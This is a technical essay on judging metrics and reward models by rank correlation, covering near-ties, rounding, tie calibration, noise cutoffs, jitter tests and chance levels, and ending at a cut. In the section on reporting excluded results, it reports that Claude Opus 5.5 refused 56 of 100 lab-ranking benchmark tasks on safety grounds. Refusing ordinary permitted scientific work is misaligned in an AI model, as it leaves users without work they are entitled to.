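They tested it on the 2024 English-German data, which included control functions from WMT. One of these uses only the source text and another uses only the reference translation, so each gives the same score to every translation of a sentence. Both had an acc_eq of 0.429 and shared last place among 26 metrics, as they should. But BLEU and chrF, two older metrics that compare a translation's wording with a reference, reached only 0.431. A third control function uses only the translation, so its score can reflect whether the German is fluent but not whether it means the same as the English. It came sixth, ahead of many metrics that use the source or the reference.

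On 2023 data, Dilanni and Deutsch also evaluated two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. For English to German, acc_eq ranked these ratings fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. An automatic metric might in principle agree with the original raters better than other raters do, but the result is at least a reason for caution about acc_eq.

To find the reason, they built perfect detectors for single categories of error and compared each detector's acc_eq with how common its errors were and how heavily raters penalised them. The Spearman correlation was 0.66 with the number of errors and 0.30 with the average penalty. acc_eq therefore favours metrics that catch frequent small errors, since a single point can turn a tie into a difference.

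Their replacement, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), works with the size of differences. For every pair of translations of the same sentence, it takes the difference Δx between the metric's scores and the difference Δy between the human scores. It then pools the pairs from all sentences and computes

PDP = Σ ΔxΔy / √(Σ Δx² × Σ Δy²).

The means drop out of Pearson's formula because each pair enters once in each direction. If all the metric's differences are zero, the formula is undefined, and Dilanni and Deutsch set the result to 0. A metric that is constant on only some sentences needs no special rule. Those sentences add nothing to the numerator, but their human differences still enlarge the denominator, so missing a large difference shrinks the correlation more than missing a small one. If people also gave all of a sentence's translations the same score, that sentence has no effect on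 the correlation.

PDP ranked the repeat human ratings first and second, and the function that takes only the translation as input sixteenth. PDP's correlation with the average penalty was 0.74, though a measure that uses the size of differences should do well on that test. PDP is more sensitive than acc_eq to a single extreme score. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this the smaller problem, because testers can find outliers by inspecting the data and clip them.

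PDP also partly deals with nearly constant scores. If a metric's scores vary widely on most sentences but only by a trillionth on one, that sentence contributes almost nothing to the numerator, whatever the order of its scores. But dividing all the metric's scores by a trillion leaves PDP unchanged, so the five scores around 0.7 that differ in the twelfth decimal place still get 1.0 if they are the whole test. They also get 1.0 from rho-a, and from acc_eq without tie calibration, because no two of them are exactly equal.

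## Rounding and tie tolerances before ranking

If a tester rounds the five scores around 0.7 to six decimal places before ranking them, all five become 0.7 and the perfect correlation disappears. The reason to round is that every score function has a *resolution*, the smallest score difference that the tester treats as real. An order based on smaller differences is not evidence of anything, so the tester should make such close scores equal before ranking them.

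A tester can tie nearly equal scores before ranking by rounding each score to a grid, or by counting two scores as tied when they differ by no more than a set tolerance. The two methods are similar but fail in different ways.

### Sparse Kendall tau

In machine learning, the practice goes back to neural architecture search, in which a program searches for good neural network designs. Training thousands of designs separately takes a lot of computation, so many methods instead train one large network, the super-net, in which all the designs share weights. They then rank each design by its accuracy with those weights. The ranking is useful only if it resembles the one that separate training would give.

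In *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021) use a modified Kendall's tau to measure how closely a super-net's ranking of network designs matches their ranking after separate training. Many designs perform almost equally well, so negligible differences in accuracy can reorder much of the ranking. The modified measure, *sparse Kendall tau*, gives two designs the same rank if their accuracies after separate training differ by less than 0.1%. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann chose this threshold for CIFAR-10, an image-classification benchmark on which good networks exceed 90% accuracy, because they consider a 0.1% gap there a significant improvement. They suggest that a larger threshold may be better for tasks with lower accuracies.

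The choice of rounding step reflects a judgement about which differences matter, and training noise can be larger than the step. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) used a benchmark with three training runs per design. The accuracy from one run differed from the mean of the other two by about 0.45 percentage points on average. That average covers both weak and strong designs, but it suggests that rounding to the nearest 0.1 points leaves much of the noise in the ranking.

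Zela and colleagues built models that predict a network design's accuracy, so that researchers can test search methods without training every network. They evaluated these models with sparse Kendall tau, which they took from a 2020 paper by Yu and colleagues, and rounded each *predicted* accuracy to the nearest 0.1% before computing tau. The two best models scored 0.817 and 0.816, and the weakest scored 0.660.

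Yu and colleagues tie designs in the reference ranking, whereas Zela and colleagues tie them in the predicted scores. Only the second method helps when the scores are nearly constant. For example, a predictor might give five designs accuracies of 94.301%, 94.302% and so on up to 94.305%, when their true accuracies are in the same order but a whole point apart. Rounding the predicted scores ties all five designs. If the tester ties only designs whose true accuracies are close, none of the five are tied and the predictor still gets a perfect tau.

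Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be low even when a search would succeed. Suppose a super-net orders the best tenth of designs perfectly, ranks them above all the others, and orders the rest at random. A search would still find the best design, but tau would be only about 0.19, because 81% of the pairs consist of two randomly ordered designs, and these pairs add nothing to tau on average. They say this almost never happens in practice, and that a larger threshold would help if it did.

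They illustrate the effect of the threshold on a benchmark of 423,624 designs. A threshold of 0.1% merged the top 3,000 designs into nine ranks and gave a sparse tau of 0.2. A threshold of 10% merged all the designs into three ranks and gave 0.3. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, which seems generous, since the coefficient rose by half and three ranks are no use for choosing a network. They do also report the true accuracy of the three designs that the super-net scores highest out of 200, a figure that doesn't depend on the threshold. (They found that sparse tau needed at least 150 designs to be reliable, far more than the five answers in a typical group.)

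Rounding scores before ranking doesn't seem to have become standard in neural architecture search, where the practice began. *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search* (2025) defines tau as 2(P − Q)/(n(n − 1)), which is tau-a with no tolerance for near-ties. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reports ordinary rho and tau and calls this standard practice. *From Regression to Inference* (2026) adds Recall@k to tau, because finding the best designs matters more in a search than ranking all of them. Recall@k addresses the case where a super-net ranks the weaker designs at random, but not the noise among designs with nearly equal scores.

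Benchmark accuracies are still noisy. *NN-Former* (2025) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.889 between the validation and test accuracies of the same networks on NAS-Bench-201, a common benchmark. If there are no ties, the two sets of accuracies order roughly one pair of networks in 18 differently. Even a predictor that reproduced the validation accuracies exactly would therefore reach a tau of only 0.889 on the test accuracies.

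### Significant digits in R

The digits.rank option in R's Wilcoxon test sets how many significant digits the test keeps when it rounds values before ranking, according to the R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*. At seven digits, the three subtractions that rounding error had ranked 3, 1 and 2 all give 0.1 and tie, as they should.

The option grew out of a mailing-list thread that Koncevičius started in 2019. The original proposal kept no rounding as the default, and the R Project changed the default only in May 2026. Some caution was reasonable, since Ben Bolker had called detecting near-ties "delicate and somewhat subjective/problem-dependent" in the 2019 thread.

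The option belongs to the Wilcoxon test, but a tester can apply the same rule to rho by rounding the scores first. Rounding to seven significant digits ties the five scores around 0.7 but not the scores 1 × 10⁻²⁰ to 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which differ in their first significant digit. Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places would tie those too. Seven digits will remove most arithmetic errors in double precision, but the setting is unrelated to how precisely a reward model can measure. If a model's scores were reliable to one decimal place, six digits of noise would still affect their ranks.

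### Nearly equal scores on either side of a rounding edge

Suppose a reward model gives five answers, in order from worst to best, the scores

0.6499998, 0.6499999, 0.6500001, 0.6500002 and 0.6500003.

The tester decides that differences below 0.1 mean nothing and rounds to one decimal place. The first two scores become 0.6 and the other three become 0.7, so the list is now [low, low, high, high, high]. The average ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 4, 4 and 4, and their deviations from the mean are −1.5, −1.5, 1, 1 and 1. The products with the people's deviations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 add up to 7.5, and so do the squared deviations of the score ranks. So

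ρ = 7.5 / √(7.5 × 10) = 0.87.

The unrounded scores span only 0.0000005, one two-hundred-thousandth of the rounding step, yet the score function still gets a correlation that most testers would call strong. Rho-a, which removes the bonus for ties, is 0.75. Rounding widened the gap in the middle from 0.0000002 to 0.1, so checking the spread of the *rounded* scores would not detect the problem.

Rounding to a coarser grid can still split a narrow group of scores, but it does so less often. If a group's position on the grid is random and its spread is smaller than the step, the chance of a split is the spread divided by the step. The effect of these splits on the average rho depends on how the tester treats constant groups. For example, a function might order every group of five answers correctly through a tiny length term, with equal gaps between scores and a spread of one hundredth of a step.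 Rounding then makes about 99 groups in 100 constant and splits the other one into two sets of tied scores. Rho is 0.71 if the split falls after the first or fourth answer and 0.87 if it falls after the second or third. The average rho is about 0.79 if the tester drops constant groups, but about 0.008 if they count as zero.

The problem is worse when a function's usual output lies near a rounding edge, because the edge can then split most of its groups. The tester can check for this by moving the grid half a step and recomputing rho. With grid points at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, all five scores above round to 0.65 and tie.

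### Why a pairwise tolerance doesn't give a ranking

A tolerance of 0.1 on the gap between two scores avoids this edge problem. All ten pairs in the example have gaps far below 0.1, so they all tie, wherever the scores lie.

Ties under a tolerance are not transitive. Deutsch and colleagues give the example of scores 1, 2 and 3 with a tolerance of 1, where 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 1 does not tie with 3. Measures that count pairs, such as tau-a and acc_eq, can handle such ties, but rho can't because it needs a rank for each item. If 1 and 2 share a rank, and 2 and 3 share a rank, then 1 and 3 must share it too.

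Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi (2024), in *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data*, had the same difficulty ranking computer programs by running time. They timed each program repeatedly and called one better than another only if the middle halves of their timings didn't overlap. In one simulated example, the timings of programs t₀, t₁, t₂ and t₃ centre on 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.43. t₁'s timings vary so much that they overlap those of both t₀ and t₂, although t₀ is clearly faster than t₂. Sankaran and colleagues consider three rankings reasonable. The table adds the rho of each against a reference that puts t₀ first and t₃ last with no ties.

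| Ranking, fastest first | rho |
|---|---|
| t₀, t₁ and t₂ tied, then t₃ | 0.77 |
| t₀, then t₁ and t₂ tied, then t₃ | 0.95 |
| t₀ and t₁ tied, then t₂, then t₃ | 0.95 |

One of their methods uses the last of these, giving each program a rank equal to the length of the longest chain of better programs above it. The choice is defensible, but readers can't see it if a tester reports only rho.

If ties are transitive and any two scores closer than some fixed distance must tie, scores that are far apart can also end up tied. For example, a hundred scores spaced at 0.9 of that distance all tie through their neighbours, even though the first and last are about 89 times the distance apart. Any transitive rule that separates those two must also separate some neighbours, as rounding does at the edge of a bin. This conflict disappears only if the scores fall into clusters with clear gaps between them.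 Otherwise, it seems best either to apply a tolerance and use a measure that counts pairs, or to round and check how much the result changes when the rounding grid shifts.

### Tie calibration

Neither method determines how large the tolerance should be. Deutsch and colleagues choose it from the data with an algorithm called *tie calibration*, which they designed for acc_eq, the share of pairs that a metric orders or ties correctly.

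The algorithm first computes acc_eq with no tolerance. It then sorts all pairs by the gap between the metric's scores and tries each gap as the tolerance, from the smallest up, counting a pair as tied if its gap is no larger than the tolerance. It keeps the tolerance with the highest acc_eq. Each metric gets one tolerance for the whole dataset. The running time grows as n² log n for n translations, mostly because of the sorting. For very large datasets, Deutsch and colleagues sample the pairs. Sampling 10% of them gave almost the same acc_eq.

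The earlier example with human scores [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2] and metric scores [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] is small enough to work through by hand:

| Tolerance | Pairs correctly tied | Pairs correctly ordered | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.40 |

The best result is 0.67, with a tolerance of 1 or 2. At 5, every pair ties, so the metric is constant. When a higher tolerance ties a new pair, that pair becomes correct if people had also tied it, and incorrect if the metric had previously ordered it correctly. Tying a pair that the metric had ordered wrongly doesn't lower the result.

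On the 2022 English-German data, calibration changed the results a great deal for some metrics and hardly at all for others:

| Metric | acc_eq without calibration | acc_eq with calibration | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.04 |
| COMET-22 | 0.325 | 0.594 | 0.11 |
| MaTESe | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.567 | 0.573 | 4 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.09 |
| REUSE | 0.319 | 0.534 | 0.47 |
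| Constant | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0 |

Each tolerance is in the metric's own units, so the values in the last column can't be compared across metrics. Before a tolerance was applied, GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality score, and MaTESe already tied about 70% of pairs, so they had little to gain from one. Metric-X and COMET-22 tied about 1%.

REUSE shows the limit of the method. Its tau-b was −0.074, so it ordered translations slightly worse than chance, but calibration raised its acc_eq by more than 0.2, to the level of the constant. A metric can always get there with a tolerance larger than its largest gap, so the constant's score is a floor. The useful figure is the margin above it, which is 0.071 for Metric-X. The floor probably also explains why BLEU and chrF scored just above the control functions in the 2024 data of Dilanni and Deutsch. (Those functions come from Perrella, Proietti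 and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*.)

Whether a tolerance carries over to other data depends on how often people tie. Deutsch and colleagues calibrated BLEURT-20 on the 2021 data and applied the resulting tolerance to the 2022 data, then did the reverse. For English to German, the tolerance differed by 0.03 between the years, and using the other year's value changed acc_eq by about 2%. For Chinese to English, the tolerance did not carry over. People had tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best tolerance on the 2021 data was close to zero. This is expected under the counting rule above, because merging pairs gains little when there are few human ties. The calibrated tolerance therefore depends on the dataset as well as the metric.

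Deutsch and colleagues calibrate the tie tolerance on the test data itself. They argue that this is fair because every metric gets its own best tolerance, and they compare it to other evaluations that optimise a setting on the test set. With one adjustable number and about 120,000 pairs, there is little room for overfitting. But a single group of five answers provides only ten pairs for choosing among up to ten tolerances, so the result could be badly inflated. Even on a large dataset, a calibrated acc_eq measures how well the metric *could* separate ties from differences, not how it will perform on new translations with a tolerance fixed in advance.

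The measure also has to handle ties sensibly. The version of tau that WMT used in 2013 leaves out every tie, so calibration could raise it by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties. Turning a pair into a tie raises acc_eq only if people also tied that pair.

Tie calibration does not remove the false perfect score, because it chooses the tolerance that gives the best agreement with human rankings, and a misleading order can happen to match those rankings. If people rank the five answers without ties, the five scores around 0.7 have an acc_eq of 1.0 at a tolerance of zero. Any larger tolerance lowers it, so the algorithm keeps zero. Dividing all of a metric's scores by a trillion also divides the calibrated tolerance by a trillion. Guarding against the false perfect score requires setting the tolerance by another method, such as estimating the noise in the scores.

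### Differences lost to coarse numbers

Rounding can also destroy useful information. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied models that score a passage's relevance to a search query. Developers often run these models in bfloat16 to save computation, which produces ties between passages that 32-bit precision would separate.

Many of the ties arise in the last step, where a sigmoid or a similar function turns the model's raw output into a score. In bfloat16, the sigmoid of any number above about 6.2 rounds to 1, so raw outputs of 7 and 8 tie, although their exact scores are 0.9991 and 0.9997. Converting the raw outputs to 32 bits before this step keeps the two scores distinct, because 7 and 8 are already distinct in bfloat16. The rest of the model can stay in bfloat16. The change takes about one line of code, needs no retraining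 and adds negligible time.

Yang and colleagues tested five models. One of their main tests used 717 English queries, each with 100 candidate passages. The table gives NDCG@10, in percent, for two of the models. The range is the difference between the best and worst results that any ordering of the ties could produce.

| Model and precision | Ties in input order | Average over tie orders | Range |
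|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker, 32-bit | 73.53 | 73.53 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, bfloat16 | 75.04 | 68.38 | 25.59 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, bfloat16 with 32-bit last step | 73.59 | 73.35 | 1.13 |
| gte reranker, 32-bit | 74.14 | 74.14 | 0 |
| gte reranker, bfloat16 | 74.48 | 74.22 | 0.97 |
| gte reranker, bfloat16 with 32-bit last step | 74.39 | 74.34 | 0.14 |

In bfloat16, Qwen3-Reranker appears to beat both the gte model and its own 32-bit version when tied passages stay in input order. Relevant passages tended to come early in the data, so this order tended to rank them above the irrelevant passages they tied with. Averaging the score over the possible orders of tied passages puts the gte model ahead, as in 32 bits, but understates Qwen3-Reranker's score by about five points. Computing the last step in 32 bits recovers nearly all of those five points, so the tiny differences that bfloat16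 erased carried information about relevance.

This result is a problem for rounding scores by default. A difference of 1 in the raw outputs became a difference of only 0.0006 between two scores near 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 would tie the two passages after the sigmoid but not before it. Rho is the same on both scales until the scores are rounded. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that tie calibration makes a related assumption, that a gap of 0.1 means the same between scores of 0.1 and 0.2 as between 100.1 and 100.2. They also tried relative gaps and found little difference for their metrics. For scores that have been through a sigmoid, though, a tester would do better to set the tolerance on the raw outputs.

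## Variance thresholds and control tests

Besides rounding scores, a tester can refuse to report a correlation for any group whose scores have a standard deviation below a cutoff. The five scores around 0.7 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², so a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ would exclude them.

A fixed cutoff like this works for only one scale of scores. Multiplying every reward by a million raises the standard deviation to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the same five scores pass. The cutoff can also exclude real differences. If a language model assigns one whole answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and another 10⁻²⁰, the second is ten billion times as likely, but a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ treats the two probabilities as constant. With very large scores, rounding error alone can exceed the cutoff, because double-precision numbers near a billion are about 10⁻⁷ apart.

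### Overall spread or measurement noise

The cutoff should therefore scale with the scores. One option is to divide each group's spread by the spread of the scores over all groups. This ratio stays the same if the tester multiplies all the scores by a positive number or adds a constant to them. It also needs no extra runs, so it works on scores published by others.

A variance threshold set as a fraction of the overall standard deviation can exclude too much when prompts differ a lot in difficulty, because the overall spread then mostly reflects the prompts. Suppose a reward model scores answers near 0 for half the prompts and near 50 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt. The overall standard deviation is about 25, so a cutoff of 5% of it would exclude every group of answers, even if differences of 1 are highly reliable. Comparing each group's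 spread with the typical within-group spread avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when the function is nearly constant everywhere, because the typical spread is then tiny too.

The other option is to compare the spread with the noise in the scores. The tester scores every item at least twice, changing something between runs that should not affect the scores, such as the random seed or the wording of the instructions. With two runs, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between an item's two scores. This needs more computation, but it measures whether the items would come out in the same order again.

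Repeating the same calculation often gives identical scores, which makes the measured noise zero and any spread look large by comparison. The noise estimate therefore needs a minimum value. This could be the gap between neighbouring numbers in the training program's number format, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for single precision near 0.7, or the smallest difference that users care about.

### Deriving a cutoff from noise

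Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, calculated how much noise a ranking can tolerate. Suppose the exact scores follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, and each measurement adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation t.

Take two items. Let D be the difference between their exact scores and E the difference between their errors. The tester sees D + E, so the pair keeps its order if D + E has the same sign as D. The standard deviations of D and E are √2 × s and √2 × t, so D = √2 × sX and E = √2 × tY, where X and Y are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1.

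If we plot X against Y, the points scatter evenly in every direction around the origin, and the chance of landing in a wedge is its angle divided by a full turn. D changes sign across the line X = 0, and D + E changes sign across the line sX + tY = 0. These lines cross at an angle of arctan(t/s). The pair changes order only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover 2 arctan(t/s) out of 2π. So

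P(the pair keeps its order) = 1 − arctan(t/s)/π = 1/2 + arctan(s/t)/π.

The table gives this probability for several ratios, along with the expected correlation between the measured and exact scores in a long list. The last column matters because the tester can't observe s directly. The measured scores have a variance of s² + t², so their spread is larger than s.

| s/t | Pairs that keep their order | Expected tau | Expected rho | Measured spread / noise |
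|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 3.1 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 6.3 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 6.4 |

A tester who wants 90% of pairs to keep their order would exclude groups whose measured spread is less than 3.2 times the noise. This cutoff is strict enough for small groups, because the measured spread in a group of five with no real differences almost never exceeds 3.2 times the noise, though it exceeds 1.4 times the noise about 9% of the time.

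The formula assumes that the errors are independent, average zero and have the same spread for every item, and that both the errors and the exact scores are Gaussian. Zuk and colleagues argue that Gaussian errors are reasonable because measurement noise is often the sum of many small random events. The independence assumption matters more here, because a small bonus for length recurs on every run and counts as part of s. A high ratio therefore shows that the order is repeatable, but not that it reflects quality.

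Comparing two runs gives a rough check of the assumptions. Both runs contain noise, so they agree with each other less often than either agrees with the exact scores. At a ratio of 3.1, they should put about 86% of pairs in the same order. If they agree on far fewer, the scores probably don't fit the model.

Zuk and colleagues applied their method to six cancer datasets in which genes were ranked by how strongly their activity correlated with patients' survival. Raw correlations violate the equal-noise assumption, so they first applied Fisher's transformation. It preserves the order of the correlations because it is an increasing function, and it gives every gene a noise variance of about 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of patients. They subtracted this noise variance from the measured variance to get s².

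The gene results also show that a cutoff based on pairs may be too lenient for choosing the best items. The measured and true top 1% of genes overlapped by about half only with around 1,000 patients, and the original studies had a few hundred or fewer. The overlap of top lists was generally much more sensitive to noise than Kendall's tau.

### An outlier among near-ties

The formula can be badly wrong when one score lies far from the rest. Suppose a reward model with a noise of 0.1 scores five answers, from worst to best, as

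0.56, 0.58, 0.61, 0.63 and 4.10.

Their standard deviation is 1.57, or 15.7 times the noise, so the group easily passes the spread check. The formula predicts that 98% of pairs keep their order. But nearly all the spread comes from the last answer. The other four differ by less than the noise, and if we add fresh noise to all five scores, only about 77% of pairs keep their order on average. Rho is 1.0 for these scores, but it would be 0 if the first four were in reverse order.

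Rounding the scores in steps of 0.32 fixes this, because the first four all become 0.64 while the last stays far above them. Rho-a, the average over random tie-breaks, is then 0.50, which reflects only that the model scored the best answer highest.

The tester could instead use a measure of spread that ignores outliers, such as the interquartile range. But that would exclude the whole group, including the evidence that the model found the best answer. So the spread check works better alongside rounding than as a replacement for it. It also excludes narrow groups that lie across a rounding edge, which rounding alone would split into different scores.

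### Why SciPy's near-constant warning doesn't protect Spearman

SciPy already has a warning for nearly constant input, but only for Pearson's coefficient. According to the documentation, the function issues it when

‖x − mean(x)‖ < 10⁻¹³ × |mean(x)|,

where the left side is the square root of the sum of squared deviations. The SciPy source code sets a higher threshold, about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² in double precision. For the five scores around 0.7, the left side is 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and the right side is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ by the documentation or 1.3 × 10⁻¹² by the code. Neither threshold triggers a warning.

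The warning signals that the computed correlation may be inaccurate, because subtracting the mean loses digits when all the values lie very close to it. Unlike a spread check, it doesn't test whether the differences between values are meaningful. It also depends on the mean, which is arbitrary for many rewards. For example, five scores of 0.7 + k × 10⁻¹³ trigger the warning, but subtracting 0.7 from each score removes it.

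The warning is even less use for Spearman's coefficient. SciPy's newer Spearman function, spearmanrho, replaces both lists with ranks and then passes the ranks to the Pearson function, so the check never sees the original scores. Untied ranks are always the numbers 1 to n, whatever the spread of the scores. For n items, the left side of the inequality divided by the mean is

√(n(n − 1) / (3(n + 1))).

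This is 0.47 for two items and 1.05 for five, and it grows with n. It is at least a hundred billion times the threshold, so no list of untied scores can trigger the warning. A tester who wants to check the spread when using rho has to check the scores before ranking them.

### Adding noise and ranking again

A jitter test shows how much a correlation depends on differences too small to trust. The tester adds random noise about as large as the measurement noise to the scores, ranks the scores again, and recomputes rho. After repeating this about a thousand times, the tester compares the average rho with the original. Noise of 0.01 lowers the average from 1.0 to practically zero for the five scores around 0.7, but changes nothing for a function whose scores are several units apart.

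Zuk and colleagues used a similar loop to check their formulas. They drew exact scores, added Gaussian noise, ranked the results and measured the agreement, with 500 repetitions for the cancer data. A tester, by contrast, starts from scores that already contain noise. Adding the same amount again makes the total noise √2 times as large, so the test is somewhat harsh on scores that only just exceed their noise.

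SciPy's documentation for another coefficient, Chatterjee's xi, also describes adding noise and averaging over many repetitions. That noise is meant to break exact ties at random, so it is too small to reorder values that differ. A jitter test needs noise large enough to reorder them.

Jittering uses no grid, so rounding edges don't affect it, and it handles the outlier above fairly well. With noise of 0.1, the average rho for that group is 0.63, a little higher than the 0.50 from rounding because the first four scores rise slightly. But the test can't detect a length term larger than the noise.

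### Chance levels from random rankings

A score that passes all these checks can still have a high rho by chance. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask AI agents to rank laboratory experiments by a measured outcome, such as a reaction's yield. For each task, they also score 4,000 random rankings the same way as the agents' answers. An agent counts as better than chance on that task only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these random scores.

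Across the 100 public tasks, the median threshold was 0.44. For the 17 tasks with fewer than seven experiments, the thresholds ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, so a rho of 0.7 would not reach them. For a single group of five answers, the threshold is 0.8.

The 13 agent configurations had average correlations between 0.23 and 0.48 after adjustment for the tasks they completed, and most of their scores were positive. But they exceeded the chance level on only 34% to 52% of tasks, compared with about 5% expected from random rankings.

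If the reference has ties, the random rankings should be compared with the same tied reference, because ties change the possible values of rho. SciPy's spearmanrho, added in version 1.17, can do this.

Tu and colleagues also apply a kind of spread check to the reference. The experts who chose the experiments avoided groups with a narrow range of measured values, since the order there more likely reflects experimental error. They also avoided series in which the outcome rises or falls with one quantity, such as a concentration, because an agent could get a high score just by extending the trend. The agents submit a strict order without scores, so a tester can't check whether an agent considered two experiments practically equal.

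### Reporting what the checks exclude

Excluding groups that fail the spread check can bias an average in the same way as dropping constant ones. *Science Prediction Universe* gives an example, although its missing results came mostly from refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks on safety grounds. When the grader gave every missing ranking a score of −1, the model's average was −0.329, second from the bottom. On the 44 tasks with a score, its average was 0.491, the highest.

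Tu and colleagues report the number of scored tasks beside each average and compare two agents only on tasks that both completed. They use the other agents' scores to check whether the missing tasks were unusual. The other agents scored 0.023 lower on the tasks missing for Opus 5.5, which is not a significant difference. They scored 0.178 higher on the five tasks missing for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, so those tasks were easier than average. A tester can similarly use other score functions to check groups that fail the spread check. If those functions rank the groups well, the function under test has probably missed real differences.

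### The checks in order

These checks fit into one procedure that uses a single number, the resolution, as both the cutoff for spread and the rounding step. With the resolution set to 3.2 times the noise, a group that passes should keep about 90% of its pairs in order, and two items with equal exact scores will differ by more than the resolution about 2% of the time.

```
BEFORE LOOKING AT ANY CORRELATION
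  shuffle the items in each group, with their scores and reference ranks
  noise      = standard deviation of repeated scores for the same item
  resolution = largest of:
                 3.2 × noise
                 gap between neighbouring numbers in the format used
                 smallest difference that users care about

FOR EACH GROUP
  if the standard deviation of the scores < resolution:
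      mark the group as excluded
  else:
      round the scores to multiples of the resolution
      result = rho-a of the rounded scores and the reference
      jitter = average rho after adding noise to the unrounded scores

REPORT
  number of groups kept and excluded
  average result over the groups kept
  average result with excluded groups counted as 0
  average jitter over the groups kept
  95th percentile of the average result for random rankings

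REPEAT WITH CONTROL FUNCTIONS
  a constant, the item's place in the file, and its word count
  (for video, the elapsed time)
```

The procedure assumes that the reference has no ties. If people tied many items and meant it, acc_eq is a better choice than rho-a.

A *control function* is a score function that carries no information about quality, so any correlation it gets comes from the test. Each control checks for a different fault. A constant score should have every group excluded, and if it still gets a correlation, the code is handling ties wrongly. An item's position in the file should get a correlation of about zero after shuffling. Word count can carry some information, since longer answers are sometimes better, but its rho shows how much correlation a preference for length could produce. Elapsed time does the same for robot videos, where a score that only tracks time gets a perfect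 correlation.

Suppose a tester runs the procedure on four groups of five answers. People have ranked each group from worst to best without ties, and the scores below are in that order. The good reward model has a noise of 0.1, so its resolution is 0.32.

| Scores from the good model | Spread / noise | Plain rho | Result | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2, 0.3, 1.9, 1.1, 2.6 | 14.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
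| 0.20, 0.90, 0.95, 1.80, 2.50 | 8.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.52, 1.38, 1.61, 1.47, 1.40 | 0.9 | −0.20 | excluded | – |
| 0.56, 0.58, 0.61, 0.63, 4.10 | 15.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The nearly constant function gives every group the same five scores around 0.7, in the right order. It returns the same numbers on every run, so its measured noise is zero and the number format sets the resolution. The tester plans to use the scores in single precision, which gives a resolution of 6 × 10⁻⁸. The spread of scores in all four groups is far below that.

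| | Good model | Nearly constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Average plain rho | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Groups kept | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average result, groups kept | 0.78 | none |
| Average result, excluded groups as 0 | 0.59 | 0 |

Plain rho ranks the nearly constant function well above the good model, and the procedure reverses this order. The good model's 0.78 is also above the chance level of roughly 0.5 for three groups of five. The gap between 0.78 and 0.59 shows how much the score depends on the excluded group, where the model could not separate answers that people had ranked.

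The comparison with the controls still matters after this result. If word count averaged 0.75 on the same groups, the model's 0.78 would be weak evidence that it measures anything besides length. A function that returned 0.7 plus 0.01 per word would pass both the spread check and the rounding, because its length term is far larger than the resolution and repeats exactly on every run. Only the comparison with word count would reveal the problem, because the function and word count would have the same correlation in every group.

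## Whether the right order is enough for a training reward

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor reward to train on. Suppose a language model gives three answers to a question, each a third of the time, and two reward models score them, from worst to best, as

[0, 0.5, 1] and [0.700, 0.701, 0.702].

Both reward models have a rho of 1.0. To train the language model (the policy), a developer would typically use a *policy gradient* method, which samples answers and shifts probability towards those that score above average. In the simplest policy, each answer has one adjustable number, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The slope of the expected reward with respect to logit i is then

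πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where πᵢ is the answer's probability, rᵢ its score and r̄ the average score.

| Scores | Slopes for the worst, middle and best answer | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.167, 0, 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 | −0.00033, 0, 0.00033 | 0.00000067 |

The second reward pushes in the same direction as the first but 500 times more weakly, so training takes 500 times as long at the same small learning rate.

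Training usually also penalizes moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. With λ at 0.1, the first reward raises the best answer's probability from 33.3% to 99.3%, while the second raises it only to 33.7%, however long training runs.

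Multiplying the second set of scores by 500 would fix both problems, but it would enlarge any noise in the scores too.

### Reward variance and slow learning

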